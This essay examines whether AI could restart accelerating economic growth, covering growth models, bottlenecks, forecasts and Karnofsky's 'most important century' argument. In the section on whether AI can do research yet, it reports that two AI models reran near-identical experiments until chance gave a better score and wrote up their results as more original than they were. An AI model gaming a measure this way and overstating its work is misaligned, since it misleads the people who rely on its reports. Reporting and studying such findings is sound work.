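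The left side is the extra idea growth that a 1% advance makes possible, and the right side is how much that advance makes further growth harder. In the hyperbolic equation for output, the same result is B = λ − θβ. With λ = 1 and no diminishing returns, B is 1, as in Kremer's simple model.

This β follows Bloom and colleagues' convention, in which it is an exponent in the equation for the percentage growth of TFP. A β of 3.1 is equivalent to a c of −2.1 in Jones's equation for the absolute increase in technology. Confusing the two would make diminishing returns look much weaker.

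Bloom and colleagues also set λ to 1. If the true λ is lower, their 3.1 is roughly an estimate of β/λ. It is still the number to compare with 1/θ, because dividing the condition by λ gives 1/θ > β/λ. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites two reviews of earlier estimates. The reviews found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort but only weak ones to the stock of ideas, which would mean that λ and β are both low. For a given β/λ, a low λ doesn't affect whether growth accelerates, but it makes any acceleration more gradual.

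The derivation assumes that θ, λ and β stay constant and that the inputs in X keep up with output. The second assumption is doubtful for machines when growth is fast. If people invest a fixed share of output and machines wear out at 5% a year, an economy growing at 30% has only about a quarter as many machines per unit of output as one growing at 3%. The condition for acceleration stays the same, but growth speeds up more slowly than the formula for B implies.

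### Three economies

The table applies the condition to a farming economy, a modern economy and an economy in which machines do most of the work. It sets λ to 1 and β to either Bloom and colleagues' 3.1 or the 1.7 that Ekerdt and Wu's correction implies. Growth accelerates if B is positive.

| Economy | θ | Growth accelerates if β is below | B if β = 3.1 | B if β = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, land earns a third | 0.33 | 3.0 | −0.03 | 0.43 |
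| Farming, land earns a tenth | 0.10 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Modern, labor and land don't grow with output | 0.65 | 1.5 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Machines do most work | 0.20 | 5.0 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

If land earned a third of output in a farming economy, which is Kremer's generous figure, the modern estimate of β would have been just high enough to prevent acceleration. But land may have earned less, and inventions may have become harder more slowly in the past. Matching Roodman's B of 0.55 would require a β of about 1.35 if land earned a third of output, or 3 if it earned 15%. So the strong diminishing returns that Bloom and colleagues found are compatible with the long acceleration in the historical record.

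In the modern economy, extra output doesn't produce extra people, and labor earns roughly 60% of output. Adding land's small share brings θ to about 0.65. Growth would accelerate only if β were below 1.5, but the estimate for the US economy is 3.1. At that value, B is −1, so the growth rate halves each time output doubles.

Even this result is too optimistic, because it depends on research effort rising with output. Bloom and colleagues measure effort as spending divided by wages. In a rich country, wages rise along with output per person, so a fixed share of output pays for about the same number of researchers each year. Without population growth, effort would be constant and the economy would follow the pessimist's path. For the same reason, a β below 1 wouldn't make today's economy accelerate, even though it satisfies the condition in the table.

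Suppose machines can do most jobs, including research, and people can buy more machines as output grows. Research effort is then no longer tied to population. If the remaining human work and land together earn 20% of output, growth accelerates for any β below 5, which is well above 3.1. As Davidson's Open Philanthropy report argues, automation could restore the link between output and labor that the demographic transition broke.

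Growth could accelerate without machines doing everything. With β at 3.1, growth accelerates once the inputs that don't grow with output earn less than 1/3.1, or 32%, of the total, which is about half their present share. With β at 1.7, the threshold is 59%, only slightly below the present share. If the whole economy were like corn, with a β of 7.2, the threshold would be 14%.

The amount of automation needed for growth to accelerate therefore depends heavily on β, which is uncertain. The estimate of 3.1 comes from one country over about eighty years, and it attributes all disappointing productivity growth to ideas getting harder to find. That makes it too high if management, regulation or competition got worse, though it could also be too low if some growth came from one-off gains, such as better education, rather than research. A value anywhere from below 1 to somewhat above 3 seems defensible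 for the economy as a whole.

Across that range, diminishing returns don't rule out renewed acceleration in an economy where machines do most of the work. A more serious problem is that θ might rise. If machines make most things cheap but can't do a few essential jobs, the people who do those jobs could earn a growing share of output. Growth could then stop accelerating even if β stayed the same.

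## Could AI restart accelerating growth?

AI could restore the feedback loop that ended when extra output stopped producing extra people. If machines can do what people do, an economy can turn output into AI workers by building data centers. Those workers can produce ideas, which raise output again. Because a loop like this made growth accelerate in the past, Davidson's default expectation is that growth will accelerate again if AI can substitute very effectively for people in both production and research.

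He also has an argument that doesn't depend on ancient population figures. Economists built many growth models to explain the steady growth of the last century. If we change those models so that capital can do the work of labor, they typically predict explosive growth.

AI workers could also multiply much faster than people ever did. Raising and educating a person takes about twenty years, whereas developers can train one AI system and run as many copies as their hardware allows. They can choose to copy their best system.

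### Machines that replace workers

In Solow's model, buying more machines eventually stops raising output, because there are fewer and fewer workers for each machine. That limit disappears if the machines are workers too. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how fast such an economy could grow even if technology never improved. People invest a share s of output and divide it between ordinary capital and AI workers, which cost c dollars each. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

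c ≤ $150,000 · s^(10/7)

To estimate c, they assume that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, which they put at 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 prices, that costs about $15,000 per worker. Growth then reaches 30% if people invest at least 20% of output, as Western countries often have.

In this model the growth rate is proportional to s and falls as c rises. The table keeps investment at 20% of output.

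| Cost per AI worker | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% |
| $50,000 | 13% |
| $15,000 | 30% |
| $5,000 | 65% |

A high-end estimate of the brain's computation, ten times the one the paper uses, implies a cost of $150,000. Robots would also raise the cost. An industrial robot costs around $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, growth would be about 7%. But the price of computation was halving roughly every two and a half years, a rate that would cut the hardware cost 16-fold in a decade.

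The table also leaves out wear and obsolescence. If AI hardware and other capital lost 30% of their value each year, growth at a cost of $15,000 would fall from 30% to zero, and people would have to invest 40% of output to bring it back to 30%. Some East Asian countries have invested that much. Still, the calculation is sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well.

Growth in this model is fast but constant, because technology does not improve. Robin Hanson got a similar jump from a simple model in 2001, from 4.3% a year to around the rate at which computing capacity improves, which he put at 40%.

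### Machines that replace researchers

If machines took over research while people still did most other work, research effort could grow with output instead of population. But growth would accelerate only if β, the strength of diminishing returns to research, were below 1.5, and the estimates for the United States are 3.1 and 1.7. So automating research alone probably wouldn't restart acceleration.

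AI could still cause a burst of growth. Suppose AI makes research effort ten times as large overnight, and effort then stays level. If technology had been improving at 1% a year, the rate would jump to 10%. With β at 3.1, it would fall to 2.4% within ten years. By then technology would be about 58% better than at the start, compared with 9% without AI.

The table combines the two kinds of automation. Where machines do most other work, land and the remaining human jobs earn 20% of output.

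| | People do the research | Machines do the research |
|---|---|---|
| People do most other work | Growth slows as population growth slows | A burst, then slower growth unless β is below 1.5 |
| Machines do most other work | A burst, then about five times the growth rate of technology | Growth accelerates if β is below 5 |

With realistic diminishing returns, growth keeps accelerating only if machines do both jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar result and consider it fairly strong evidence for explosive growth, since the same theory explains past growth well. But they put some weight on theories in which institutions matter more than the number of researchers. If those theories are right, a much larger workforce might not be enough to cause explosive growth.

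### What if a tenth of the work stays manual?

Machines might never do everything, which could limit how much AI raises growth. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 chapter by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, finds that automating research could raise growth or even produce a singularity. But it also finds cases in which machines do nearly all the work and growth stays modest, because a few essential tasks hold back the rest. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who explained why services such as live music get more expensive as factories become more productive.

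Suppose production consists of 100 equally important tasks, and AI learns to do 90 of them. The people who did those 90 tasks move to the other ten, so each manual task gets ten times as much labor as before. Let m be the amount of machine work on each automated task, relative to the human work it replaced. How much output rises depends on how well extra work on one task can make up for too little on another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 0.5 and output starts at 1,

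1/output = 0.9/m + 0.1/10

| Machine work per automated task (m) | Output | Share of income going to manual tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 53 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 92 | 92% |
| Unlimited | 100 | 100% |

Manual tasks eventually dominate costs, and output can never rise more than 100-fold. But by the time manual tasks account for half of all income, output is already about 50 times as large. With β at 3.1, growth would stop accelerating when the manual share passed about a third, which in this example is when output has risen roughly 32-fold. If the whole 100-fold rise took less than about 18 years, growth would average more than 30% a year.

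The result depends on how strong the bottlenecks are. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor in the United States range from 0.45 to 0.87, so 0.5 is near the cautious end. But those estimates describe how firms combine today's machines with today's workers, and the elasticity between automated and manual tasks could be lower. If it is one third, the limit falls from 100-fold to 32-fold. If displaced workers also can't move to the remaining tasks, the limit falls to about threefold, and a threefold increase would be explosive only if it happened within about four years.

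More than a tenth of the work might also stay manual. For example, if AI systems remain unreliable or pursue the wrong goals, companies may require people to check the systems' work and make the important decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which a quarter of tasks stay manual and the elasticity is one third. Output could then rise at most eightfold, and they accept that this could plausibly prevent explosive growth.

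They also point out that the last tasks AI learns are worth the most, because each one removes a remaining bottleneck. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited machine work, suppose AI takes over one more of the original 100 tasks every year. Growth is 2.3% a year when AI does ten tasks, 4% when it does 50, and 23% when it does 90. Slow growth early in automation would therefore be weak evidence about the later stages.

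### What growth rates do recent models predict?

*GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, introduces a more detailed model. In the model, investors pay for chips and for research on hardware and software. The resulting computing power determines what share of tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" the economy can run, and part of the extra output pays for more AI. Growth in the model during the transition is 2 to 20 times its recent real-world average of about 3%.

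Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe what surprised them about the results. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. They then added three kinds of friction:

- AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they invest less.
- Investors think there is an even chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks.
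- Workers who lose a task to AI can't move to another one.

With all three, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

The result for full automation partly reflects GATE's assumption that enough computing power can eventually automate any task. Investors in the model may doubt this, but it holds regardless of what they believe. The model also assumes that software can replace manual workers without robots.

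The model's near-term predictions are poor. Its default settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. The same settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners planned for their Stargate data centers. Potlogea and Ho suggest several explanations for the gap, including fear of regulation, and concede that investors may see something important that the model leaves out.

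GATE is cautious in leaving out improvements in technology outside AI, so AI can't speed up medicine or materials science in the model. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), explains that letting all technology respond would often make growth hyperbolic, and the model's method for choosing investment can't easily handle unbounded consumption. GATE therefore mostly tests what happens when machines replace workers, with research limited to better chips and AI software.

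Other models give much lower numbers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. The lowest estimates come from Daron Acemoglu and from Arnon, who used the Wharton Budget Model. Filippucci and colleagues produced two estimates, the second for the OECD, and Aghion and Bunel produced one. Anton Korinek modeled an economy in which AI outperforms most workers.

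| Estimate | Predicted effect |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | Adds 0.07 points a year to TFP growth |
| Arnon (2025) | Output 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 |
| Filippucci and colleagues (2024) | Adds 0.25–0.6 points to TFP growth |
| Filippucci and colleagues (2025) | Adds 0.4–1.3 points a year to labor productivity growth in the most exposed countries |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | Adds 0.5–1.3 points a year to TFP growth |
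| GATE with frictions, AI able to do 40% of tasks | 12% growth |
| Korinek (2024) | Productivity growth that could exceed 18% |
| GATE with default settings, AI able to do 30% of tasks | Growth that may exceed 20% |

Much of this gap comes from different assumptions about what AI can do. Acemoglu considers only the near-term adoption he thinks is realistic, and Aghion and Bunel start from the tasks that GPT-4, a model from 2023, could do with extra software. They expect the gains to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas. These estimates are of little use for predicting growth in an economy where machines can do most jobs. But GATE predicts fast growth even when AI can do only 30% of tasks, so the models also differ in how much growth they predict from a given amount of automation.

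### Energy, materials and experiments

Even an economy with unlimited AI workers needs energy, land and factories. Limits on these inputs must eventually stop growth, but perhaps not before it becomes explosive. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries roughly a thousand times as much energy as people use, and cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that this leaves room for output to rise about 100-fold without any improvement in efficiency.

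The time needed to build things is a more immediate problem. For output to grow 30% a year, the stock of factories, power plants and equipment must grow about that fast too. China's economy has sustained growth of around 10% a year and peaked at about 15%, so the world would have to grow twice as fast as China did at its peak. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is feasible because AI could help with the building. They also find that a delay of a few years between investing and getting new AI workers lowers growth only slightly.

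They use history to estimate the risk of an unforeseen bottleneck. After farming began, growth rates rose by a factor of about 30 before slow population growth stopped the acceleration. If bottlenecks appear at that rate, there is about a 40% chance of hitting one before growth becomes ten times as fast. Their own estimate is substantially lower, partly because a rapidly growing number of AI workers could raise output for a while even without better technology. A single past bottleneck is very little evidence for either number.

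Research has delays of its own, because some experiments can't be rushed. Suppose a project takes nine months of thinking and programming and one month of waiting for an experiment. If AI makes the thinking and programming instantaneous, the project goes ten times as fast. If half the time is waiting, it goes only twice as fast, however many AI researchers are available. Thorstad makes a similar point about AI itself in the paper that Harris summarizes. Progress in AI needs improvements in search, storage and computation, and whichever is hardest to improve can slow the rest.

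A commenter on that summary replies that researchers can often substitute one input for another. If AI developers run short of data, they can look for methods that need less of it or use computing power to generate more. This works better in software than in medicine. AI could run more drug trials at once and choose more promising drugs, but a trial measuring a drug's effects over five years would still take five years.

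### Regulation and slow adoption

Governments might restrict AI, or businesses might take decades to adopt it. Training the largest models requires enormous data centers, which are hard to hide and so easier to regulate. A law could also slow growth without stopping AI development. If courts and hospitals had to keep people in charge, those people's work would become a manual bottleneck like the ones in the example above.

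Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Any country that allowed AI could gain enormously, and bans would get harder to enforce as better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance. They expect controls on AI to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, and less well than the regulation of nuclear power.

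Their historical example is England, which tried to keep its industrial technology from foreigners by banning machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took machines and plans abroad anyway, and England had repealed the bans by the 1840s. This shows how hard it is to stop a valuable technology from spreading, but it is weaker evidence about domestic rules on using a technology, which are what would matter for courts and hospitals.

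Slow adoption doesn't depend on governments agreeing, so it may be the more durable obstacle. If automation raises output 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth averages 12% a year, which is extraordinary but not explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu think the slowest plausible transition would take 30 to 40 years, with growth averaging 26% to 36%. But their range comes mainly from estimates of when AI will be able to do each task, and businesses may take much longer to reorganize around it.

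### Growth of 30% has no precedent

The world economy has never grown at close to 30% a year. Davidson accepts this as an objection but doesn't find it decisive. Growth of 3% would have looked just as strange when the economy was growing at 0.3%, and he thinks 120 years of steady growth is too short a record to rule out another increase. China's growth shows that a large economy can expand several times as fast as the richest countries when it adopts existing technology. This supports the claim that people can build factories quickly, but not that they can invent quickly.

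In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for early signs that computers were about to cause explosive growth. He reasoned that if they were, productivity growth should be speeding up, capital should be earning a rising share of income, and information technology should make up a rising share of capital. Some of these shares had risen slowly, but productivity growth had not sped up. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

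More recent evidence hasn't clearly changed that result. Karger and colleagues describe signs in early 2026 that AI was affecting some groups of workers, especially young people in occupations exposed to AI, but they say its effect on the whole economy is hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations.

Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that an explosion had not begun, but they might give little warning of one. In the example where AI takes over one task in 100 each year, growth is still only 4% when half the tasks have been automated. The capital share could also mislead, because when manual tasks become bottlenecks, the people who do them earn a growing share of income even as machines do more of the work.

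### What do forecasters expect?

The most comprehensive expert survey Davidson found on growth up to 2100 was from 2018. Every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year. But the survey didn't mention AI, and the experts rated their own expertise on the question at only 6 out of 10.

Karger and colleagues asked about AI directly in a March 2026 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. They surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with excellent track records, and the general public. The median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year in every group. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

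The economists surveyed gave, on average, a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

If that happened, the economists expected US growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, and the experts as a whole expected around 4%, close to the US growth rate of 1870–1913. The experts also thought the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55%, with AI causing about half of the decline, or roughly 10 million lost jobs.

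Economists gave several reasons for expecting growth to stay near its usual pace. New technologies have historically taken a long time to affect the whole economy, and businesses may be slow to adopt AI. Other reasons were an aging population, government policy and possible shortages of infrastructure. Survey respondents were told that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it, so a respondent could accept the rapid scenario and still expect slow adoption.

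The forecasts are far below what the growth models predict for such capable AI. Raising growth from 2.5% to 3.5% for 25 years would make output about 28% larger. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited machine work, automating only 12 of 100 tasks has the same effect. The economists must therefore expect AI to do a small part of the work it is capable of, or expect much tighter bottlenecks than those in the example.

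Karger and colleagues find that disagreement about growth comes mostly from differing views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from differing views of how fast AI will improve. Even among economists, growth forecasts for a scenario of rapid AI progress vary widely. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. They report that Davidson tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

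### Can AI do research yet?

The growth models assume that AI can replace researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of that assumption at Epoch AI. Two leading AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to invent a method for training AI that would work as well as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the paper. Each had 3,000 hours on specialized chips and had to do the whole project, from coming up with ideas to running the experiments and interpreting the results.

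GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for the extra time its method took. It seems to have used techniques it had already learned. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look more original than they were. Someone would have to check all their work, which reduces the time AI saves.

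Newer models with prior knowledge of the human method still didn't fully match it. This suggests that AI has trouble both finding research ideas and carrying them out. However, the test covers only one discovery, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

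Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

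The two studies are compatible. If AI does half the work in a research project almost instantly, the project takes half as long, even if people still have all the good ideas. AI has improved fastest at tasks that are easy to check automatically, such as programming, and does worse when success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

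If people remain essential to research, doubling its speed is a one-time gain. To restore the feedback loop, AI would have to keep taking over more of the remaining work, including the work that requires judgment.

Both studies also test only one link in the loop, from AI workers to new ideas, and only for ideas about AI. Potlogea and Ho note that some researchers expect AI to improve its own software ever faster without more chips or rapid economic growth. For world output to accelerate as well, that AI would have to speed up research in other fields and take over much of the physical work, which neither study measures.

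## What does the "most important century" argument take from the growth record?

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky published a series of blog posts arguing that this could be the most important century in human history. His central claim is that if AI systems could do everything people do to advance science and technology, the world might quickly change beyond recognition, and the resulting civilization could spread through the galaxy and last for billions of years. He put the probability that this is the most important century at 15–30%, depending on how one defines "most important".

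Karnofsky uses the history of growth mainly to make the claim that this could be the most important century sound less far-fetched. That history suggests that the present is already a strange time, and it offers a mechanism by which AI could make growth explode.

### Why can't 2% growth last?

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, argues that growth of a few percent a year only seems normal because nobody alive remembers anything else. It began a couple of centuries ago, and it must end fairly soon by the standards of human history. To show this, he adapts a calculation by Robin Hanson:

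1. If output grows 2% a year, roughly the rate in the richest countries, it doubles every 35 years.
2. After 8,200 years, it is 1.02^8200 times its present size, or about 3 × 10^70.
3. On a high estimate, our galaxy has the mass of 4.5 trillion suns. If all of that were hydrogen, the lightest atom, the galaxy would contain about 5 × 10^69 atoms.
4. Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's entire world economy.

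The true limit is tighter, because nobody can travel more than 8,200 light-years in 8,200 years, and the galaxy is much larger than that.

The date depends much more on the growth rate than on the exact number of atoms. At 2% growth, output rises tenfold every 116 years, so a millionfold error in the count would move the date by only 700 years. At 3% growth, the economy reaches the same size in about 5,500 years, and at 0.5% it takes about 33,000.

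In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that growth of 0.5% a year might leave enough time to reach other galaxies. But new territory can't keep up with exponential growth for long. A civilization expanding at the speed of light reaches a volume proportional to the cube of the time elapsed. If matter were spread evenly, the supply within reach would be growing by 0.5% a year after 600 years, but by only 0.03% a year after 10,000.

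Faster growth would reach the limits sooner. Karnofsky calculates that an economy could keep doubling every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for about 20. He concludes that growth must eventually fade away, speed up until it hits a limit, or end in a catastrophe.

### Does the calculation say anything about this century?

If growth of 2% a year can last at most another 82 centuries, ours is one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be, unless the economy repeatedly collapses and grows back. This doesn't mean that growth is about to change, because the calculation is also consistent with an economy that grows 2% a year until the year 7000 and then gradually stops growing. If 2% growth were equally likely to end in any of the 82 centuries, the chance of its ending in the next hundred years would be 1.2%.

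In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill accepts that present growth can't last and considers this the strongest argument that we live at an unusually influential time. His main reservation is that the argument gives no reason to single out this century from the others in the next few millennia.

Some of Karnofsky's readers made a similar point by asking him to call them in a few thousand years. Karnofsky replies in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that a few thousand years is very short compared with the billions that may lie ahead, and that far more people will live in that future than in the next few generations. This is a reason to care about how growth ends, but it isn't evidence that growth will end soon.

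Judged by growth alone, the last century or two are better candidates for the "most important century" than this one. Karnofsky agreed, when Patel pressed him, that they look more special.

### The Duplicator

Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* uses a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* to explain how growth could speed up. Someone walks in, and two identical people walk out. The copy is already an adult with all the original's skills and memories, unlike an ordinary clone. Karnofsky assumes that people can make as many copies as they like, at some cost for each.

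With a Duplicator, the most sought-after people would no longer be scarce. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could pursue every experiment she now has no time for. The larger effect would be on the ideas feedback loop. Since the demographic transition, extra output has made people richer without making them more numerous. A Duplicator would let people use extra output to make more people, who would have more ideas.

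In Karnofsky's numerical example, 100 people produce 100 units of output a year. It takes 10 units to make one new copy, and the 100 people have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5%. The table assumes that the number of ideas rises in proportion to the number of people, and compares this economy with one whose population stays at 100.

| Year | Output with copying | Growth over the next year | Output without copying |
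|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 16% | 100 |
| 5 | 189 | 21% | 122 |
| 10 | 607 | 38% | 155 |
| 15 | 6,429 | 146% | 198 |

Without copying, growth stays at 5% a year. With copying, it passes 100% within 15 years.

The example leaves out diminishing returns to research, though Karnofsky acknowledges them in a footnote. They would slow the acceleration but probably not prevent it. If people could copy workers as easily as they build machines, land would be the main input that didn't grow with output. With land earning 5% of income, growth would accelerate for any β below 20, and the estimate of β for the US economy is 3.1.

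The thought experiment therefore supports the claim that growth would probably explode if someone built a technology for copying minds, but it is not evidence that anyone will. Karnofsky thinks sufficiently capable AI, or detailed computer simulations of people, would have the same effect, but whether either will arrive this century is a question about technology.

### Growth could simply fade

The limits calculation fits a slow decline in growth at least as well as an explosion, as Magnus Vinding, a writer on ethics and the long-term future, argued in Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017). World growth peaked in the 1960s, and he asks what would happen if it fell the way it rose, so that each doubling of output after 1965 mirrored one before it.

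| Year | Output (2012 = 1) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 | 3.5% |
| 2037 | 2 | 1.8% |
| 2082 | 4 | 1.0% |
| 2162 | 8 | 0.5% |
| 2372 | 16 | 0.25% |
| 2992 | 32 | 0.13% |

After nearly a thousand years, output is only 32 times as large, so the number of atoms in the galaxy never limits growth. Vinding says the symmetrical model deserves some weight, though he doesn't claim that this will happen. He says it would be overconfident to be more than 90% sure of seeing faster growth again.

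By 2021 he had become more definite. Vinding (2021), in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, says an explosion is not the most likely outcome, citing slower progress in science and computer hardware. He also notes that many machines are close to their physical limits. Electric motors, for example, are already about 90% efficient, so they can't become ten times as efficient, but an economy can also grow by building ten times as many. He also wrote that the rapid growth in computing power used for the largest AI training runs did not appear to have continued after 2018, but it did.

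Karnofsky's reply to Patel also works as a reply to Vinding. If growth fades from 2% to almost nothing, the period of 2% growth will have been the fastest in history, so we still live in an unusual time. That is true, but the present would be just as unusual if nobody ever built transformative AI, so its being unusual is little evidence that anyone will.

### Could growth need fewer materials?

Another objection is that people could keep getting richer without using more matter. They might want better music, medicine or virtual worlds instead of more steel. MacAskill observes that the US economy grew by about 50% over two decades without using more energy.

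In a reply to Hanson on Econlib (2009), the economist Bryan Caplan imagined a universe containing one person and one excellent virtual reality machine in which that person is a god. If value depends on experience, counting atoms may be the wrong way to find its limit.

In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky agrees that this is conceivable. It would be enough for one person to have a new experience that people valued at 10^71 times the world's current annual output. To convey how good that experience would need to be, he describes someone who cares only about the average outcome and values their own life at no more than a year of world output. That person would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having the experience. If there were one person for every atom in the galaxy and all of them took the gamble, probably none would win.

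Karnofsky also imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth a year of world output, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person who enjoys a year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, world output would reach that total in about 9,000 years. (He says 9,150, but he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each person's year would have to be 20 billion times better still.

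Karnofsky doesn't present this as a proof. He assumes that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever people really value, which economic statistics may not measure. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue more generally, in *What is the upper limit of value?*, that even value in a much broader sense than economic output has a finite limit, though a far larger one, unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. Even raising the limit by a factor of a trillion trillion would allow only about 2,800 more years of 2% growth.

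The objection therefore casts more doubt on the figure of 8,200 years than on the conclusion that steady growth must end. It also makes the calculation even less useful for estimating when the change will happen.

### How strong does the evidence need to be?

MacAskill's main objection is about prior probability, not growth. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that we are among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million before looking at any evidence. Raising that to 1 in 10 would take evidence about 10 million times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. He says a clinical trial that just reaches statistical significance provides a ratio of about 3. He thinks it much more likely that people who believe they live at the most important time have made a mistake.

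In *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?*, Karnofsky says something close to this once made him hesitate. He answers that we already know our century isn't a random one. If humanity has billions of years ahead, for example, we are among the earliest people who will ever live. He also distrusts any rule that would lead people living in the most important century to conclude that they weren't.

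The table shows how much his starting point matters. The last column gives the ratio needed to reach a 20% chance that this is the most important century.

| Starting assumption | Starting chance | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| A random century from humanity's past and an equally long future | as low as 1 in 100,000 | 25,000 |
| A 10% chance that a galaxy-wide civilization begins within 100 centuries | 1 in 1,000 | 250 |
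| One of the 80 fastest-growing centuries | 1 in 80 | 20 |

In the podcast interview, Karnofsky uses the last row to argue that moderate evidence about AI could be enough. This is the most the growth record contributes to his argument, and it depends on the doubtful assumption that the most important century must be one of the 80 fastest-growing. MacAskill considers someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually high growth. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that 10% gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance, as in the second row.

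Karnofsky also considers the objection that the world economy has grown a few percent a year for two centuries, and that growth should already be speeding up if AI were about to transform it. He finds this reasonable, and says it makes him especially skeptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036. But he doesn't think it justifies demanding extraordinary evidence for forecasts covering the whole century, because the growth rate has changed enormously over thousands of years.

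This reply doesn't require past growth to have been hyperbolic. Separate growth modes would also show that large changes are possible, as Karnofsky says in *A note on historical economic growth*, though a single jump would be weaker support. The limits calculation wouldn't change, since it uses only the present growth rate.

### What moved the forecasts

Karnofsky gave transformative AI a better than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. These numbers come mostly from evidence about AI. He told Vinding that, based on current economic trends alone, he would put the chance of a growth explosion this century at perhaps 5–10%. He later told Patel that he doesn't expect the old acceleration to resume by default, because the demographic transition broke the feedback loop. He explained that he wrote the posts about our strange time only to answer people who find the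 claim about AI too wild to consider.

MacAskill has since changed his mind about AI timing, also for reasons unrelated to ancient growth. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said he now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He thought, after an informal comparison, that forecasts based on how particular technologies work had done better on COVID-19, solar power and AI than forecasts based on steady long-run trends. He also gave a reason to single out the next decade that can't be found in the growth record. Spending on AI is rising from a tiny share of the world economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

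## Can a projected explosion date be read as a date for transformative AI?

Roodman's curve reaches infinite output in a median year of 2047, and Davidson calculates that it gives even odds of 30% growth by 2043. After studying Roodman's model, Davidson considered an argument for using these dates to forecast AI and decided that it wasn't reliable. The argument is that if growth will reach 30% by about 2043, and only AI could make the economy grow that fast, then transformative AI should arrive somewhat earlier.

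The blog post *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* uses the model to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. Under the full version of Cotra's tenfold test, which assumes that people use the AI wherever it is profitable, output should more than double within four years of the AI's arrival. On the median path of Roodman's model, output roughly doubles between 2037 and 2040, which puts transformative AI at about 2037. By the formula for the curve, the first four-year doubling starts a little earlier, around 2034. Output is close to infinity on about a tenth of the simulated paths by 2037 and a fifth by 2040. Moving those dates ten years earlier gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2030.

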